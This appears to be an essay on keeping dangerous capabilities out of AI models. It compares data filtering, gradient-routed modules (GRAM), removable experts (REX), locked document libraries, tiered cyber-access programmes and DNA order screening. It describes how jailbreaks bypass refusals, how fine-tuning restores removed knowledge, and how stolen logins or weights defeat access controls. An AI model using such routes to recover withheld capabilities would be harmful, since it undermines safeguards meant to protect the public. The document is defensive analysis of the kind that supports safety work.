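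The objection is especially strong against filtering. A user who gets a refusal at least knows that the model is withholding something, and can ask elsewhere or look for a way around it. A filtered model may give no sign that anything is missing, and a jailbreak can't recover what the model never learned. The qualities that make filtering a better safeguard against weapons would also make it a better tool for censorship. However, only someone who controls a model's pretraining can filter its data, and doing so takes far more money and expertise than rewriting a finished model's standing instructions.

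Openness about the filter would make abuse easier to detect. The code for the filter in *Deep Ignorance* is public, so outsiders can examine what it screens for. Commercial developers could also publish their code, or at least name the subjects they exclude. Users of their models could then check whether a filter described as a defence against biological weapons also removes political material, although a government bent on censorship wouldn't volunteer that information.

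## What would protection that rests on a real key look like?

A developer can check who is asking instead of withholding a dangerous subject from everybody. Kerckhoffs's principle then becomes fairly easy to follow. The developer can publish the whole design, because an outsider who has read it still lacks a valid login. If somebody steals a login, the developer can cancel it and issue another. The weights also have to stay secret, and they are a much worse secret to rely on because nobody can cancel a stolen copy.

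Engineers had worked out most of the rules for such systems by 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out several of them in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One is least privilege, which means giving every program and user only the privileges they need for the job. Another is to base access on permission instead of exclusion. A refusal guardrail works by exclusion, since the model answers unless it recognises a request as dangerous. A mistake may therefore let an attacker in without anyone noticing, whereas a mistake in a system based on permission usually locks out a legitimate user, who will complain.

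Most chatbots don't follow the principle of least privilege. A student who wants help with an essay uses the same weights, with the same knowledge of virology, as a virologist designing a vaccine.

### A core and one module per subject

The most thorough remedy would be to train a separate model for each group of users, leaving out whatever that group doesn't need. Roland and colleagues call this the gold standard, but each model would need its own pretraining run. In July 2026 they proposed an alternative, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which is meant to achieve the same result with a single run.

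Each layer of a language model contains a block that processes the representation of each word separately. GRAM keeps this block as the core and places much smaller blocks, called modules, beside it. There is one module for each dual-use subject. The output of these blocks is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂ · E₂(h_in) + … + m_N · E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the input, E₁ is the core and the other E's are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Training and use go as follows:

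1. The developer labels each batch of training text as general or as belonging to one of the subjects.
2. On general text, the core is on and learns. In a fifth of these batches, in the main test, the training program also switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.
3. On virology text, say, the core and the virology module are both on. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from only half of these batches.
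4. After training, the server switches on the modules that a user has permission to use and leaves the rest off.

The half in the third step is a compromise. If the core learned from more of the virology text, the complete model would be better at virology, but more of the subject would remain when the module was off. SGTM, the earlier method that confines a subject to weights the developer can delete, uses similar training for a single removable part. GRAM's four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations. A vaccine laboratory could have only virology, while a company that runs nuclear power stations could have nuclear physics and cybersecurity.

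### How well the modules separate

For their most realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. The code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language, stood in for a company's private software. Each module had 49 million weights.

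They measured each model with a compute ratio, which is roughly the inverse of the slowdown used in the research on token filtering:

compute ratio = s(L) / s(L₀)

Here L is the model's loss on a subject, L₀ is the final loss of an ordinary model trained on everything, and s is the number of training steps the ordinary model took to reach a given loss. A ratio of 1 means the two models predict text on the subject equally well. A ratio of 0.5 means the model does only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

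GRAM came close to separately filtered models on both the subjects it kept and those it switched off, and it was nearly as good as the ordinary model on general text. Switching on all four modules didn't make it worse at virology. GRAM provided five versions (the core alone, and the core with each subject) from one training run, whereas separate models would take five. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, the method still worked with 20 modules, although it separated the subjects slightly less well.

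GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed half the labels. Its average ratio on subjects whose modules were switched off was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtered models. The filtered models learned from the unlabelled documents as if they were harmless. GRAM learned from them too, but most of that knowledge apparently went into its modules.

A ratio of 0.60 is still far from complete removal of the knowledge, partly because a model can predict most of the words in a virology paper from general English. Roland and colleagues found that switching off a module mainly hurt predictions of a few specialised words. But they measured only loss, so their results don't show how well the restricted model could answer a question about a virus or find a flaw in a program.

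They also trained models in seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Larger models fell further behind ordinary ones on the subjects they lacked but stayed close on the others. They suspect that a small model gains mostly general language skill from a virology paper, while a larger one learns more of the virology itself. The trend is encouraging, but the two largest sizes had only one run each, and GRAM's result for the virology it was meant to keep did not fit the pattern at 5 billion weights.

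The researchers tested how easily the missing subjects came back by fine-tuning each model on about 0.5 million tokens of relevant text. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, and much better than an unlearning method. But the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as much text, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of what is missing. Larger models seemed more resistant, which may be partly because the researchers used the same 0.5 million tokens at every size. That was a little over 1 percent of the text on each subject for the 800-million-weight model, but only about 0.2 percent for the largest.

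This weakness matters less on a hosted model that customers can't fine-tune. It also doesn't matter to someone who steals the complete model, because they get the modules with it.

A developer might prefer a simpler method that trains the core on filtered text and then trains a small add-on for each subject. It did about as well as GRAM in the main test and would disrupt existing training less. But the add-ons interfered with one another when several were used at once, and missing labels hurt this method as much as they hurt filtering. Roland and colleagues admit that GRAM would be complicated to put into production, and they don't know whether later training, such as reinforcement learning, would blur the boundary between the core and the modules.

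### Adding removable experts to a finished model

GRAM has to be part of pretraining, so it can't help with a model that already exists. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finished models made of separable parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Two of the three models tested had 256 experts per layer and used eight for each token.

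REX begins by finding the eight experts in each layer that dangerous text activates most relative to general text. It copies these as new experts and weakens the originals. In the next stage of training, dangerous text changes only the new experts, general text is processed without them, and the router learns to send each kind of text to the right experts. The developer then removes the new experts and treats the remaining model with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's representations. Putting the new experts back gives authorised users a full version.

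The table shows scores on WMDP's biology questions, in percent. Guessing would score 25.

| Model | Original | Full version | Experts removed | Fine-tuned as full version, then removed | Removed, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 63.0 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 55.7 |

On Qwen3.5, the experts account for 48 points of the difference between the two versions. The restricted version scored 5 points lower on MMLU than the original model, mostly because of losses in biology and health.

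Jin and colleagues emphasise the fifth column, where the developer fine-tunes the full version and then removes the experts. Most of the dangerous knowledge that returns during this training goes into the experts and is removed with them. Qwen3.5 with RMU alone scored 78.3 percent after the same training. But members of the public would have only the restricted version, so the last column is a better guide to what they could do with it. In that column, ordinary fine-tuning on instructions without life-science material restored 60 percent of what Qwen3.5 had lost.

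The reason seems to be that much of the knowledge never moved into the removable experts. Removing them lowered Qwen3.5's score only to 62.9 percent, and RMU caused the rest of the drop. Fine-tuning brought the score back to almost exactly 62.9 percent, which suggests that it undid RMU but did not recover what was lost with the experts. Intern-S2 followed the same pattern, and Gemma 4 recovered less. REX is therefore more convincing as a way to serve two versions of a hosted model than as protection for a model that anybody can download.

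### A filtered model and a locked library

A developer could also keep the dangerous subject out of the weights and store the relevant documents in a restricted library. The server would search that library only when an approved user, such as a virologist, asks a question, and would add suitable papers to the prompt. In the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models answered well once they had the right abstract, which suggests that this would work for questions of fact.

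Keeping hazardous papers in a library separate from the model's weights would make least privilege easy to apply in detail. The developer could give a laboratory that studies influenza the papers on influenza but not those on smallpox, and could record which documents each user's questions retrieved. Changing a user's access wouldn't require retraining the model, and someone who stole the weights wouldn't get the library.

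But a library can't supply skill. Giving a manual to a model that has read little code won't make it good at finding software flaws, so modules suit cybersecurity better. Locking up papers that are free on the internet is also pointless. In biology, the lock would mainly protect unpublished work and collections that took an expert a long time to put together.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

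The access programmes that AI companies run now are mostly for cybersecurity. OpenAI's is called Daybreak, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced its two tiers, Blue and Red, in August. At the end of November, OpenAI described them as follows:

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can have it | Any customer | Approved individuals and organisations | Approved organisations |
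| Typical work | Reviewing and repairing code | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | Authorised test attacks, research on flaws |
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

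Applicants describe their work and prove who they are, and OpenAI also considers how much they could contribute to security more broadly. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and it must also be turned on for the request itself. In OpenAI's coding app, it is off by default. This applies the principle of least privilege, since an engineer who is only fixing a web page doesn't need a model that will write attacks.

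Some refusals remain even in the Red tier. When OpenAI extended an earlier version of the programme in May, it still blocked help with stealing passwords, deploying malware and breaking into other people's systems, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*. Approval also doesn't include "zero data retention", under which OpenAI keeps no copy of a customer's requests. Customers with this arrangement must set up a separate system for safety checks before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

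GPT-6 Cyber is the most restricted of these models. OpenAI released it on 5 November to a small number of approved customers because of its potential for attacks, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that, in early results, the model developed working attacks for 948 of the 1,724 known Linux flaws it reproduced, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found 81 new flaws in Firefox that the browser's maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity, and Mozilla soon began releasing fixes.

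Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and Mythos, the less restricted version of the same model, to approved organisations. Earlier in 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* described a market split between those who wanted to limit such models to invited groups, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and those who wanted to give them to as many verified defenders as possible, so that attackers wouldn't have the advantage.

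How much this protection relies on a key depends on what the login unlocks. Outsiders can't send requests to GPT-6 Cyber at all, so a jailbreak is useless to them without a stolen account. But a Red customer who turns on Daybreak for GPT-6.2 Astra is using a model that the public can also use. Refusals and filters block the public from the same knowledge, and someone who gets past them doesn't need approval. Fable and Mythos have the same problem. A key fully protects a shared model only if the server can switch off the ability itself, as GRAM tries to do.

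### Stolen logins, insiders and weights

Kerckhoffs worried about the number of people who carried a secret, and the same concern applies to an access programme. Suppose 2,000 approved organisations have 25 users each, and each user has a one in 1,000 chance of having their login stolen in a given year. The developer should then expect 50 thefts a year. If a better login system reduced the chance to one in 100,000, the developer would expect one theft every two years.

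OpenAI has required such a system since June. Approved users must have phishing-resistant authentication, such as a physical security key that doesn't work on a fake login page. Customers who reach GPT-6 Cyber through their own software must also connect from approved network addresses, so a thief needs more than a copied password. OpenAI forbids customers from sharing their credentials and requires them to report suspected misuse immediately. It admits that checking identities won't prevent all abuse. An attacker can have a real job and a real passport, and the developer then depends on monitoring.

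Unlike a stolen login, stolen model weights keep working after the theft is discovered. When GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the company tightened the isolation of its systems and encrypted the model's checkpoints, the saved copies of its weights, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Encryption protects stored copies, but it doesn't by itself protect a copy in use, because a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them.

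Some newer chips keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor. Before such a chip receives the decryption key, it has to prove which software it is running, so that even the data centre's staff can't simply read the weights out of memory. This is like the hidden key in a DVD player, except that the defender owns the machine. The protection is much weaker against someone with physical access. In 2025, academic researchers with such access defeated several of these systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

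Insiders are harder to stop because some of them need access. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended mechanisms that need two keys where possible, and gave the example of a bank's safe-deposit boxes. In May 2025 Anthropic described a similar rule, that a second person must approve access to the weights. It also limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. If a model has a trillion weights of one byte each and data can leave at one megabyte a second, copying the weights out takes more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic's standard at the time did not aim to stop the most sophisticated insiders, or governments that specifically targeted the company.

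### Who is left out, and who decides

Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red. Since the Blue tier keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, an independent researcher must usually either go without the best models or accept their refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

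O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that access goes to companies that can afford expensive contracts, while their products depend on free software whose volunteer maintainers have no security budget. He accepts that giving some defenders a head start is useful, but the maintainers will face the same attacks once similar models are widely available, and may also have to deal with a flood of flaws that better-equipped people have found in their code. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which began in September, offers $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support to organisations that protect essential services. This helps those who can't pay, but not anyone OpenAI declines to approve.

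The company makes that decision itself, and may suspend a customer without a refund "in its sole discretion". Such broad powers are useful in an emergency, but they also let a private firm decide which security companies, universities and countries get the strongest tools. Governments can overrule it, as the United States did in June when it barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's new models. Publishing the criteria and allowing independent appeals would make these decisions fairer without weakening the protection, because its security is supposed to depend on the credentials, not on secret rules for issuing them.

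### What happens when the weights are public

A login can't protect an open-weight model, because users can run the weights without going through the developer's server. If a developer released a GRAM model with all its modules, a user could switch on the virology module by changing a 0 to a 1. The developer has to leave that module out of the release, which gives the public something close to a filtered model. Protection then depends again on how much data and computing it takes to restore the subject, and a test with 0.5 million tokens provides little evidence about that.

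The developer could still offer approved users the missing part on its own servers, either by running the full version there or by publishing a filtered model and keeping the restricted library to itself. If anyone obtained and shared a module, the protection would end, just as one unlocked copy of a film was enough for everybody.

### Checking orders for DNA

Some checks work whichever model an attacker has used, because they control access to a physical product rather than to information. Somebody who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs the DNA, and most laboratories buy theirs from companies that make it to order. Many of these companies compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. A laboratory with a good reason can still get its order, so this is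 a form of access control too.

The large suppliers have mostly screened orders voluntarily, through an industry group founded in 2009. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. An executive order in May 2025 called for a replacement within 90 days, but the government missed that deadline. At the start of 2026, no federal law required every supplier to screen its orders, and Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, while Britain's 2024 guidance was voluntary.

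Screening has some of the weaknesses of a filter. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them, although updated software caught most. When screening is voluntary, a customer turned away by one company can also try another that doesn't screen, which no software update can prevent.
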